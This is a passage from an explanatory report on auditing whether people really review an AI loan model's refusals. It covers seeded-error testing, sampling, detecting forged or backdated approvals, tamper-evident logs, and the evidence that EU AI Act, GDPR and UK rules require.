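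If the auditor seeds 50 errors and the underwriters catch 35, their catch rate is 70%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, runs from about 56% to 81%. The auditor can confidently reject a claim that the underwriters catch 95% of such errors, but can't tell whether they catch 60% or 80%.

The result also gives a rough estimate of harm. If reperformance had shown that the AI was wrong in 2% of its 40,000 recommendations, 800 applicants would be at risk of wrongful refusal each year. If underwriters caught 70% of these errors, 240 applicants would still be wrongly refused. The confidence interval for the catch rate puts that number between about 150 and 350, without accounting for uncertainty about the 2%. This estimate assumes that underwriters catch real errors about as often as planted ones.

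Fifty errors are too few to judge individual underwriters. An underwriter who caught nine of 12 errors would have a catch rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 91%. The lender should not discipline anyone based on such an uncertain result.

The auditor also has to count how often the underwriter rejects correct recommendations. An underwriter who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 planted errors but would also approve thousands of loans that the lender should have refused. The test therefore needs some seeded files where the AI's recommendation is correct, or a comparison with the reperformed sample.

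### Objections to seeded errors

Seeding errors adds to staff costs, though perhaps less than managers fear. At eight minutes a file, 50 seeded errors would take the underwriters less than seven hours a year. Preparing them would take another 100 hours if a specialist needed two hours to build and check each one. The expense is easier to justify for 40,000 loan refusals than for a system that produces 200 low-stakes outputs a year. For the smaller system, the auditor might do better to reread a large share of the real cases.

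A more serious worry is that the test could cause the harm it is meant to measure, for example if an underwriter approved a planted refusal and the software sent it to a real applicant. In a hospital, a false result in a patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment. The lender can reduce the danger by using fictional applicants and a separate system that blocks the release of any seeded file, which the auditor tests first. Seeded files also delay real ones, because reviewers' attention is limited. If the auditor can't safely separate the test from live work, a simulation on a copy of the system is better, although reviewers will know they are in a test.

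Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files. Fictional applicants might have unusually short credit histories, addresses that don't exist or income figures that end in three zeros. With only four underwriters, anyone who noticed the pattern would soon tell the others. They could then catch every seeded error while still approving files with real errors, and the test would make a bad review look excellent. Using varied files based on past errors helps prevent this. The auditor can also compare the catch rate for seeded errors with the rate for real errors found through reperformance. A much higher rate for seeded errors would suggest that the underwriters can recognise the planted files.

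Planting errors makes them more common, so reviewers may catch more of them even if they can't tell which files were planted. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images that imitated baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fifty planted errors spread over 40,000 files would hardly change what an underwriter expects to see. If the auditor put all 50 into one week's work, the underwriters would see errors far more often than usual and would probably catch more of them.

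The comparison with airports is also limited because a gun in a suitcase is easy to classify, whereas two competent underwriters may disagree about whether a self-employed applicant's income is stable. Auditors can seed only errors that have a clear right answer, such as a misread payslip or an outdated debt. Underwriters may be good at catching those and still miss poor judgments. They may also miss an AI that refuses too many applicants from one neighbourhood, because each refusal could look reasonable on its own. Finding that kind of error requires comparing outcomes across many applicants.

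## How many review records must be checked, and can they be trusted?

To check whether an underwriter reviewed each of the lender's 40,000 refusals, an auditor usually starts with a sample. The sample supports a conclusion about the rest only if it is large enough, comes from a complete list of refusals and contains genuine records.

### What a clean sample rules out

Auditors use attribute sampling to estimate how often a yes-or-no condition holds in a population, meaning all the items they want to draw a conclusion about. At the lender, the auditor selects refusals at random and checks whether an authorised underwriter approved each one before the letter went out. A refusal that fails this check is called a deviation.

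Suppose a share *p* of all refusals are deviations. One randomly chosen refusal passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them all pass with probability of about (1 − *p*)^n. After a clean sample, the auditor wants to know how high *p* could be before such a result became implausible. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

95% upper limit on the deviation rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

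| Refusals checked, all reviewed | Upper limit on the deviation rate | Unreviewed refusals at that limit | Chance of a clean sample if 400 refusals went unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | about 4,500 | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | about 2,000 | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | about 400 | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 40 | almost zero |

If 1% of the refusals (400) went out unreviewed, an auditor who checked 25 refusals would find no unreviewed ones about 78% of the time (0.99^25 ≈ 0.78). A clean sample of 25 is therefore weak support for the lender's claim, although a sample that size would probably reveal a complete breakdown in the review process.

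The formula does not include the population size. A clean sample of 59 gives nearly the same limit for 400,000 refusals as for 40,000, so a large organisation doesn't need a huge sample, but it also can't justify a small one by citing the percentage of refusals checked.

Even a sample with no missing reviews can't prove that an underwriter reviewed *every* refusal. If one of the 59 sampled refusals had no review, the claim would be false, and the upper limit on the deviation rate would rise from 5% to about 8%.

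### Sample sizes in an official manual

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) gives these sample sizes for controls that operate more often than once a week:

| Sample size | Deviations the auditor can accept |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

Each row supports 90% confidence that the deviation rate is no more than 5%. GAO auditors generally use 90% because they also learn about the control from walkthroughs, observation and other tests. When they test directly whether transactions complied with a law or contract, they need at least 32 items if the related controls are effective (80% confidence) and at least 58 if those controls are ineffective (95% confidence).

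The table assumes a population of more than 5,000. For a smaller one, a specialist can calculate a reduced sample, but the reduction is generally small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the population.

These numbers depend on a tolerable rate of 5%, which may be too high for the lender. Its policy requires a review of every refusal, and 5% of 40,000 is 2,000 people. An auditor who tolerates only 1% needs a sample of 230 with no failures for 90% confidence, or 299 for 95%.

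GAO tells auditors not to apply the table to an extended sample. Under that rule, an auditor who finds one deviation in 45 refusals cannot check another 33 and use the row for 78, which allows one deviation. Extending the sample gives a bad control a second chance to pass. If the true deviation rate were exactly 5%, the control would pass the original test 10% of the time but the extended one about 14%.

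If the lender can't find the record for a sampled refusal, and no other evidence shows that a review took place, GAO counts the missing record as a deviation. The auditor may replace a sampled item only when the test doesn't apply to it, for example because the lender cancelled the letter before sending it. The auditor should also consider whether missing records could be a sign of fraud.

Auditors often want to check suspicious cases too, such as refusals approved just before a holiday. GAO allows such targeted selections, but the results apply only to the selected items. If 20 of 50 suspicious refusals had no review, the auditor could not infer that 40% of all refusals had none. Auditors also need a separate sample for each group they want to draw a conclusion about. To set a 5% limit for each of the four underwriters at 95% confidence, the auditor would need 59 clean files from each, or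 236 in total.

### Sampling the letters, not the reviews

The auditor has to draw the sample from a list of outputs, such as the letters sent, and then look for the review of each one. As in a walkthrough, the auditor can't start from the review log, because all 299 entries drawn from it would show a review even if 400 refusals had bypassed the underwriters.

Financial auditors similarly choose the direction of a test according to what they are checking. To check whether a company has recorded all its sales, GAO suggests starting from the shipping log and tracing shipments to the accounts. To check whether the recorded sales really happened, the auditor starts from the accounts and looks for supporting documents. At the lender, tracing letters to reviews reveals missing reviews, and tracing reviews to letters and applications can reveal invented ones.

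The auditor should also test the list of letters, because an engineer may have produced it with a query that leaves out one office or one type of refusal. The auditor should watch the query run, read its filters, look for duplicates, and compare the list with a record the loan software didn't produce, such as the mailing company's invoices. The auditor can also check the total. If the lender decided 100,000 applications last year and granted 59,000, it should have refused 41,000, so a list of 40,000 would be missing 1,000 refusals.

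The auditor then reconciles the letters with the reviews by matching each letter to an approval of the same version of the same recommendation. Comparing totals isn't enough, as these invented figures show:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Refusal letters sent | 40,000 |
| Approval records | 40,000 |
| Letters with a matching earlier approval | 39,600 |
| Letters without one | 400 |
| Approvals without a matching letter | 400 |

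The totals are equal, but 400 letters have no valid approval. The 400 unmatched approvals may be innocent, such as test entries or second approvals after an edit, or somebody may have created them to make the totals equal.

### When a computer can check every refusal

If the letters and approvals are in databases with common identifiers, a computer can match all 40,000 in minutes, so the auditor does not need to sample for missing reviews. If the data are complete and reliable, the matching will find all 400 missing reviews, whereas a sample of 25 would probably include none of them. The same program can check whether each approval came before the letter, whether the account belonged to an authorised underwriter on that date, and whether the review was shorter than a plausible minimum.

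According to GAO's manual, testing every item is generally most suitable for a few large items. That guidance makes sense when a person has to read each document, but it matters less when comparing timestamps.

The program will also report false alarms. If the mailing system's clock runs two minutes slow, some letters will appear to have gone out before their approvals. The auditor has to investigate the exceptions, or a sample of them if there are thousands, before calling them deviations.

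A full match answers only questions whose answers are in the data. It can't establish whether Osei read the payslips or whether the refusal was right. For those questions, the auditor still needs to have people repeat a sample of reviews, or to test reviewers with seeded errors. A full match also can't establish whether the log entry is true, even if the auditor checks 40,000 records instead of 59.

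### Backdated, copied and borrowed approvals

Auditors are often ill-equipped to detect a forged record. According to the PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, an archived standard on fraud, audits rarely involve authenticating documents, and auditors aren't expected to be experts in doing so. People who collude can also produce false evidence that a control operated.

Some of the best-documented cases come from audit firms. In April 2016 the PCAOB's staff issued an alert about auditors who altered their files for inspections. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns Auditors against Improperly Altering Documents* reports evidence that auditors had created documents shortly before or during an inspection, backdated them, and handed them over without revealing when they had made them.

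PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight*, which lists cases up to February 2017, reports 33 disciplinary orders for failing to cooperate with inspections and 28 related to investigations. Most of these orders involved altered documents. The PCAOB used them to revoke the registration of 18 firms and bar 45 people from working for registered firms. Bramwell's *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes* describes a later case in which the PCAOB permanently barred a partner who had created, modified and backdated workpapers and given them to inspectors. These are only the cases the PCAOB caught, so they don't show how common it is to alter documents.

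The rules allow some late additions. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) explains that audit firms then had 45 days after releasing a report to complete the file. After that they could add information but not delete any, and each addition had to show its date, its author and the reason for it. New rules in the Federal Register (2024) shortened the deadline, partly to leave less time for improper alteration. The lender could adopt the same practice. If Osei remembers in December why she changed a letter in October, the software should store her explanation as a December note and keep the October record unchanged.

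An auditor can test for backdating by checking evidence that the person who falsified a record may not control, such as backups. An approval dated 14 October should appear in the backup from the night of 15 October.

People can also sign too early. In a case summarised on Mondaq, an audit team that had fallen behind schedule signed blank or incomplete workpapers, a practice known as "predating". Similarly, an underwriter could approve the whole morning's queue at nine o'clock and read the files afterwards. The timestamps would be accurate even though no review had preceded the approvals.

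The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the US audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud in May 2024. The SEC (2024) found that staff had copied workpapers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and reviews that neither the partner nor the separate quality reviewer had done. In its order, the SEC counted at least 1,625 affected public filings and disclosures. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a total of $14 million and accepted permanent suspensions, without admitting or denying the findings.

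The electronic sign-offs carried the names of the partner, the quality reviewer and a staff auditor, but one employee had applied them all within seconds, according to the law firm Debevoise (2024). Another law firm, Winston & Strawn, adds that the employee used multiple usernames. The timestamps revealed the problem, which an auditor would have missed by checking only that three authorised people had signed each file.

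Software could do the same under an underwriter's name. If an engineer stored Osei's password in a script, the log would record every automatic approval as hers. The auditor can compare approvals with sign-in records, devices and the leave calendar, and look for approvals made at three in the morning or exactly every ten seconds. It also takes little time to ask Osei whether she recognises a random selection of the decisions logged under her name. A careful forger could vary the timing, so the lender should also prevent automated accounts from approving refusals.

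More recent allegations concern Delve, a US start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses an organisation's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary by lawyers, cites an Inc. article about a whistleblower's allegations that Delve fabricated evidence of controls and produced fraudulent reports for hundreds of customers. Delve's founders deny the allegations. The Tech (2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's student newspaper, reported in April that they called the anonymous posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

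The dispute is unresolved, so it isn't evidence that such fabrication took place. Whether or not it did, the lawyers' advice still applies. They say a customer should ask who performed the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, and when the testing took place. They also think reports of "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should make readers curious.

### Making later changes visible

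Cryptography can make it much harder to alter a record without leaving a trace. The simplest method is a hash chain, which uses the short codes computed from a record's content:

1. The software saves the first review record and computes its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second record, then computes the second record's hash.
3. It repeats this for every new record, so each hash depends on all the earlier records.
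4. An auditor recomputes the hashes in order. If someone has changed a decision from "rejected" to "approved", that record's hash no longer matches the copy in the next record.

Someone who controls the whole log could change the decision and recompute every later hash. The lender could guard against this by sending the latest hash to its auditor each evening. If anyone later changed that day's records or earlier ones, the recomputed hash would not match the auditor's copy.

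A digital signature links a record to a secret. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key, with which anyone can check signatures but nobody can make them. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, a draft specification, describes signed receipts for a system that allows or blocks requests to an AI model:

1. The software computes a hash of the request.
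2. It creates a receipt with that hash, the outcome, the model's name, the time and a few other fields.
3. It puts the fields in a fixed order and format, because the same data in a different layout would not match the signature.
4. It signs the result with the private key.
5. The auditor rebuilds the same format from the receipt and checks the signature with the public key.

The auditor must obtain the public key separately from the receipt, for example from the organisation's official website. Otherwise, a forger could sign a false receipt with a new private key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would be valid for that key.

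Signatures and hash chains still leave an organisation free to show different logs to different people. A public transparency log is meant to expose this. It relies on a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one:

1. The software computes a hash for each record in a batch.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a new hash for each pair, repeating this until only one hash, called the root, is left.
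3. It signs the root, together with a hash that links it to the previous batch.
4. The organisation publishes the signed root, and outsiders keep copies and compare them.
5. To prove that one record belongs to the batch, the organisation supplies the record and the few hashes needed to recompute the root. For 40,000 records, 16 hashes are enough.

Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, works on this principle. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a prototype for AI decisions that covers the first three steps and the proof, but not publication. Beshane warns that without an outside witness, a dishonest signer could keep two versions of the log or leave out records before signing the batch. Someone could also replace the whole log with an older valid copy. A person who had kept a signed receipt for a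 missing record could then challenge the operator to produce it.

Beshane also measured how much the prototype slows down when it waits for a record to reach permanent storage before reporting a decision. If it doesn't wait, a power failure just after the report can erase the only evidence. On one laptop-class processor, waiting cut the prototype's speed from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240 and raised the typical delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16.

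That difference could matter for a busy AI service but not for the lender, because at 240 a second the software could save a year's refusals in under three minutes. The lender therefore has no good reason to release a letter before it has safely stored the review record. The test ran on a single machine with a simple fixed rule in place of an AI model, so other systems will have different speeds.

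### A draft standard for recording human review

*A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts* (Dawkins, 2026) applies these methods to people who check AI-written text. It proposes a signed "human review" record for a public log. (SCITT, or Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is a general design for such logs.) The record is meant to support a claim to an exception in the EU's AI Act, which requires organisations to disclose that certain published text is AI-generated unless it has undergone human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

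The organisation first logs a hash of the AI's text. After the review it adds a second record, which contains:

- a link to the first record
- the reviewer's role and country, and the time of the review
- the type of review, which is a substantial edit, a factual review or approval only
- a hash of the text after the review
- optionally, the reviewer's reasons

Before accepting the second record, the log service checks that the first one exists and came from the same organisation. An auditor can later check that the AI's text came before the review. If the reviewer claims a substantial edit but the two hashes are the same, the claim is false, because nobody changed the text. Different hashes don't prove that the edit was substantial, since moving one comma also changes the hash.

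Dawkins treats "approval only" as weaker evidence. In a legal dispute, the person checking the record should look for a factual review or a substantial edit. But the organisation selects the label, and a reviewer who only clicked "approve" could choose "factual review", in which case the label would be no better as evidence than an ordinary sign-off.

Neither Dawkins's proposal nor Chueayen's specification is an approved internet standard, so an organisation that uses either format can't describe it as one. Dawkins submitted the proposal as an individual draft on 25 May 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF had not adopted it, and that version expired on 25 November 2026. Chueayen's specification is also an individual draft, due to expire on 9 February 2027.

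### What a valid signature leaves open

If the signature on a receipt is valid and the auditor has the right public key, then someone with the private key signed exactly those fields and nobody has changed them since. Chueayen explicitly states that the signature proves little else, and most of the gaps below come from Chueayen's draft. The gap about the named person comes from Beshane, whose prototype doesn't verify the user's identity.

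| What remains open | How it could go wrong at the lender | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| When the record came into existence | The lender signs a record in December and gives it an October time | A public log or an independent timestamp service |
| Whether any records are missing | 39,600 signed approvals are all valid, but 400 letters have none | Reconciliation with a list the lender doesn't produce |
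| Whether the named model ran | The record names version 4.2, but the software ran version 4.1 | Evidence from the computer platform that ran it |
| Whether the named person acted | A script approves refusals under Osei's name | Sign-in and device records, interviews |
| Whether the decision was correct | Osei approves a refusal that misreads a payslip | Repeating the review |
| Whether someone stole the key | A thief signs false records with old dates | Records of when each key was valid, and a public log |

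Missing records are the most serious problem for the lender's claim. If the records were numbered in sequence, an auditor could tell that someone had deleted number 5,012, but a refusal that never reached the review software would never have received a number. The log would then have no gaps in its numbering and would be correctly signed, yet it would omit the 400 people whose refusals nobody reviewed. An auditor could find them only by comparing the log with the letters.

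If each underwriter had a personal signing key on a physical device, the auditor would have better evidence of who approved the refusal, because the approval must have come from someone with Osei's device. That person could still have approved it without opening the file.

### Protecting customers and reviewers

Detailed review records contain applicants' financial data and show how long each underwriter spent on a file. More people can misuse or leak this information if the lender copies it into an audit system and keeps it for years.

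Logging only hashes can still expose personal data. A hash can't be reversed, but an attacker can guess the original content, hash each guess and look for a match. If the lender logged a hash of an applicant's income in whole pounds, an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly 200,000 possibilities up to £200,000 in a second or so. Chueayen therefore tells organisations to treat the hash of a request as potentially personal data. They can prevent guessing by computing the hash with a secret key, but then outsiders without the key can't check it.

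An applicant may have a right to have her data erased, but removing her record from a hash chain would make the chain look tampered with. Dawkins proposes deleting the content but keeping the hash, the signature and the proof that the record was in the log, and considers this enough to satisfy the EU's right to erasure. Chueayen's warning casts some doubt on that, because anyone who guessed the deleted content could confirm the guess from the hash. The lender could reduce this risk by adding a long random number to each record before computing its hash, and deleting that number along with the content.

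Erasure also limits the auditor, who could then confirm that a record had existed but not what it contained. Before designing the log, the lender should decide how long it needs to keep the content, subject to any legal minimum.

Dawkins protects reviewers' privacy by banning names from the public log and allowing only a role, such as "senior editor". But an auditor who sees only "underwriter" can't tell whether Osei or a colleague approved the refusal, or whether that person had the authority to do so. The lender could log a code for each underwriter and keep the list of names in a separate, restricted file. With only four underwriters, though, colleagues could often use the rota to match codes to people.

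Managers may also want to use the log to rank underwriters by speed. An underwriter who expects this has a reason to hurry, which would weaken the review the log is supposed to document. The lender could let auditors see individual times but give managers only team totals, except to investigate a specific suspected failure.

The lender could also limit the data by sampling. It could keep the basic fields for all 40,000 refusals but, after a short period for complaints, keep the full screen for only 300 chosen at random. The software would have to choose them after the underwriter had decided, so that nobody could take more care over those files. An auditor could still use the 300 to estimate how well the reviews worked. But if an applicant complained after the short period, the lender would probably no longer have a copy of what the underwriter saw.

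## Which kind of evidence do laws and regulators require?

How much the lender has to record depends partly on the law. Some rules require people to review AI outputs and require the organisation to record who did. Others require a real review but let the organisation decide what to record, so it could review every case properly and still be unable to prove it in court.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

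The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover the lender's loan model if the lender operated in the EU. The model would still be high-risk if underwriters checked its results. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not systems that profile people, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. Predicting from an applicant's finances whether she will repay a loan is profiling.

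The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the lender bought its loan model from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Evidence for the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Provider | Run a quality management system, documented in written policies, procedures and instructions | The supplier's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the model |
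| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | A screen that explains each recommendation, and a reject button that works |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Permissions, training records and staffing figures |
| 12, 19 and 26 | Both | The provider builds in automatic logging, and each keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | The event log of the loan software |

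Article 17 calls for policy-level evidence, and Articles 14 and 26 mostly for system-level evidence. None of them requires a person to approve every output of a high-risk system. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which might mean approving each refusal or watching the system and stepping in. As the deployer, the lender must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions called for a human check of every refusal, the lender would have to carry out the checks, and an auditor could assess the lender against them.

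The logging rule is fairly general. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes that logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. A log of inputs, scores and errors could serve all three without recording which underwriter reviewed a refusal.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such logs are not enough to comply where people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from confusion about roles or from nobody exercising oversight, and a log of system events does not record either. This is one reading of Article 12, which regulators and courts have not had to test because the duty doesn't apply yet.

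The six-month minimum could also be too short. If the lender deleted its logs after six months, the entry for a January refusal would be gone by the time the applicant complained in August. Other laws may require longer storage, and the Act requires banks and similar institutions to keep these logs with the documents they must already retain under financial law.

### When the high-risk duties apply

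Guides to the Act give conflicting dates because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The official text is the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit, employment and biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices

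Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the lender installed its loan model in 2026 and never changed the design significantly, these duties might never apply to the model.

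The delay left most of the wording on oversight unchanged. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. They let providers scale their quality management to the size of their organisation, provided they keep the rigour needed to comply. They also weaken a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence.

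So in December 2026, an auditor can't report that the lender has breached Article 14 or 26. The lender could still choose them as audit criteria.

### What a conformity assessment examines

Before placing a high-risk system on the market, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment can follow one of three main routes.

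Most systems on the list of sensitive uses, including those for credit, take the route of internal control, in which the provider assesses itself. Annex VI of the Act, reproduced in *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, gives the provider three tasks:

1. Verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, including those on oversight and logging.
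3. Verify that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

Biometric systems may need an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated for this work. According to VDE, a German technology organisation, this assessment is mandatory when the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications aren't available. Providers that have applied those standards or specifications may use internal control instead. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and monitors the quality management system after approving it.

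AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product, so a medical device with AI goes through the procedure for medical devices. As part of that procedure, the assessor must check that the AI meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Since the July amendments, the Act has also explicitly required the procedure to include an assessment of the provider's quality management system.

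All three routes focus on the provider's organisation, documents and product, so they produce policy-level and system-level evidence about the provider. None involves sampling the lender's refusals to check whether underwriters reviewed them. For a loan model, no outside body has to be involved. If the provider gives the lender a declaration of conformity, the auditor can ask for the accompanying instructions on human oversight.

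### Two people for every biometric match

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by Bluenote Logic, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12(3)(d), as given in myctrl.tools' *Article 12.3(d)*, requires the system's log to identify those people.

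Suppose a stadium lawfully used such a system and it matched a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. Two trained employees would each have to confirm the match before staff turned the visitor away. An auditor could search the log for matches that only one employee confirmed, or that were confirmed after staff turned the visitor away.

This is the Act's clearest demand for event-level evidence. It requires a fixed number of reviewers and a record of who they were, neither of which the general logging rule expressly requires. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, automatic log entries for the separate verifications could be sufficient. The Future of Life Institute reproduces this recital with the Act.

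Like any sign-off, the log entries would not show how carefully either employee compared the faces, so the auditor would check whether the software hides the first employee's answer from the second. The auditor might also test both employees with some false matches.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. An auditor of a police system would have to check the national law before treating a record with only one name as a breach.

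### An EU code that accepts a policy as proof

The AI Act's rules on AI-generated text, which have applied since 2 August 2026, require much less evidence. Under Article 50, organisations must label such text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text can be exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Dawkins's proposed record is meant to support this exemption. The rule does not cover the lender's refusal letters, which are private correspondence, but it would cover an AI-written report for investors on a listed lender's website.

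The European Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 (2026) allow this exemption only if people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text, which must include checking facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, and neither is an automated review, a cursory approval or "the mere existence of an editorial policy". If an AI substantially changes the text after the human review, the exemption no longer applies.

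A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives organisations a way to demonstrate that they comply. Its authors were independent experts whom the EU's AI Office had appointed. In the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, Commitment 4 covers the human-review exemption. News organisations and other media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Every other signatory that uses the exemption needs a policy for human review or editorial control, containing at least:

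- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the measures and staff that ensure adequate review before publication

The code states that signatories do not have to document individual reviews. Signatories can therefore support a claim about individual texts with policy-level evidence and some system-level detail about staffing.

The first draft, from December 2025, required more. According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* (2025), to avoid labelling a text, an organisation had to document the responsible person's identity, the review measures, the date of approval and a reference to the final approved version. The date and the version reference would have been event-level evidence, because each belonged to a particular text.

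Both were gone by March 2026. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), asked for "minimal documentation" showing that the published texts had been reviewed. This documentation had to identify the responsible person and include the overview of measures and staff. It was somewhat unclear whether a general description could show that a particular text had been reviewed. The June version settled this by replacing "documentation" with "policies" and adding the sentence about individual reviews.

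### Reasons for and against the code's approach

In March, the drafters gave a general reason for the direction of these changes, saying they had made voluntary the parts of the first draft that went beyond the Act's obligations. Article 50 requires a review and editorial responsibility for the exemption, but it doesn't mention a record of the review. The European Commission's web page likewise describes the code as adding no requirements or administrative burdens to those in the Act.

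The burden could be real for a small organisation that approves texts by email or in conversation, but it would be slight for one whose publishing software already stores the editor's name, the time and the final version. Detailed notes on how editors reviewed a story might also reveal to a regulator who had supplied the information, and the code protects journalists' sources and editorial independence.

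The lower stakes are also an argument for requiring lighter proof for published text. Readers can inspect an article and complain about its errors, whereas a loan applicant usually can't see how the lender reached its decision. A missing label will often do less harm than a wrongly refused loan. But the rule also covers some texts that matter a great deal, such as public storm warnings or advice on disease.

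The main objection is that the code's proof doesn't show that the condition for the exemption was met. Under the Commission's guidelines, a text can qualify only if somebody has actually examined it, so a policy alone isn't enough. A signatory could have the policy, name a responsible editor and employ enough reviewers, yet publish an AI-written article that nobody had read. Its Commitment 4 paperwork would look the same as if it had reviewed everything.

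The rule about later changes is even harder to check without individual records. If an editor approved the lender's report on Monday and an AI tool rewrote two paragraphs on Tuesday, an auditor would need the approved version and the time of approval to establish that the exemption had lapsed. The December draft would have required a record of the version and the date.

Signing the code may also affect what regulators ask for. Once the Commission has assessed a code as adequate, it and the national authorities focus on whether signatories have carried out the code's measures. Organisations that haven't signed must show by other means how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with those in the code, and can expect more detailed requests for information. Companies that infringe Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,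 with a lower cap for small businesses.

The law firm William Fry concludes in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* that organisations will need documented editorial workflows that name who is responsible. This advice is compatible with the code, which lets signatories record more than the minimum.

### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

Data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. These decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has given explicit consent, and the person usually has a right to have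 a human look at the case.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. This rules out a literal reading of "solely", which would allow the rubber stamp that Green warned about. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also told organisations to record, in their assessment of the privacy risks, how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage.

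The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. If the underwriters nearly always followed the score, their names on the refusals would not be enough to show that a person had made the decisions. An auditor would want evidence of what else they considered.

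The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and the organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, but people must still be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the older law, that for a review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. An auditor applying the 2025 Act should check for newer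 guidance from the regulator.

The GDPR and the UK law both make organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with data protection principles, but neither prescribes a log entry for every human review. How organisations demonstrate compliance is largely up to them until somebody challenges a decision.

### The evidence that Uber lacked

Drivers brought such a challenge against Uber after it deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud. They argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that specialist employees had investigated and decided the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's explanation in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023.

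The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had described a process that involved employees, but it had not adequately explained their qualifications and level of knowledge. There was also no evidence that anyone at Uber had spoken personally with the drivers before deactivating them. The court held that the deactivations fell under Article 22 and that the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

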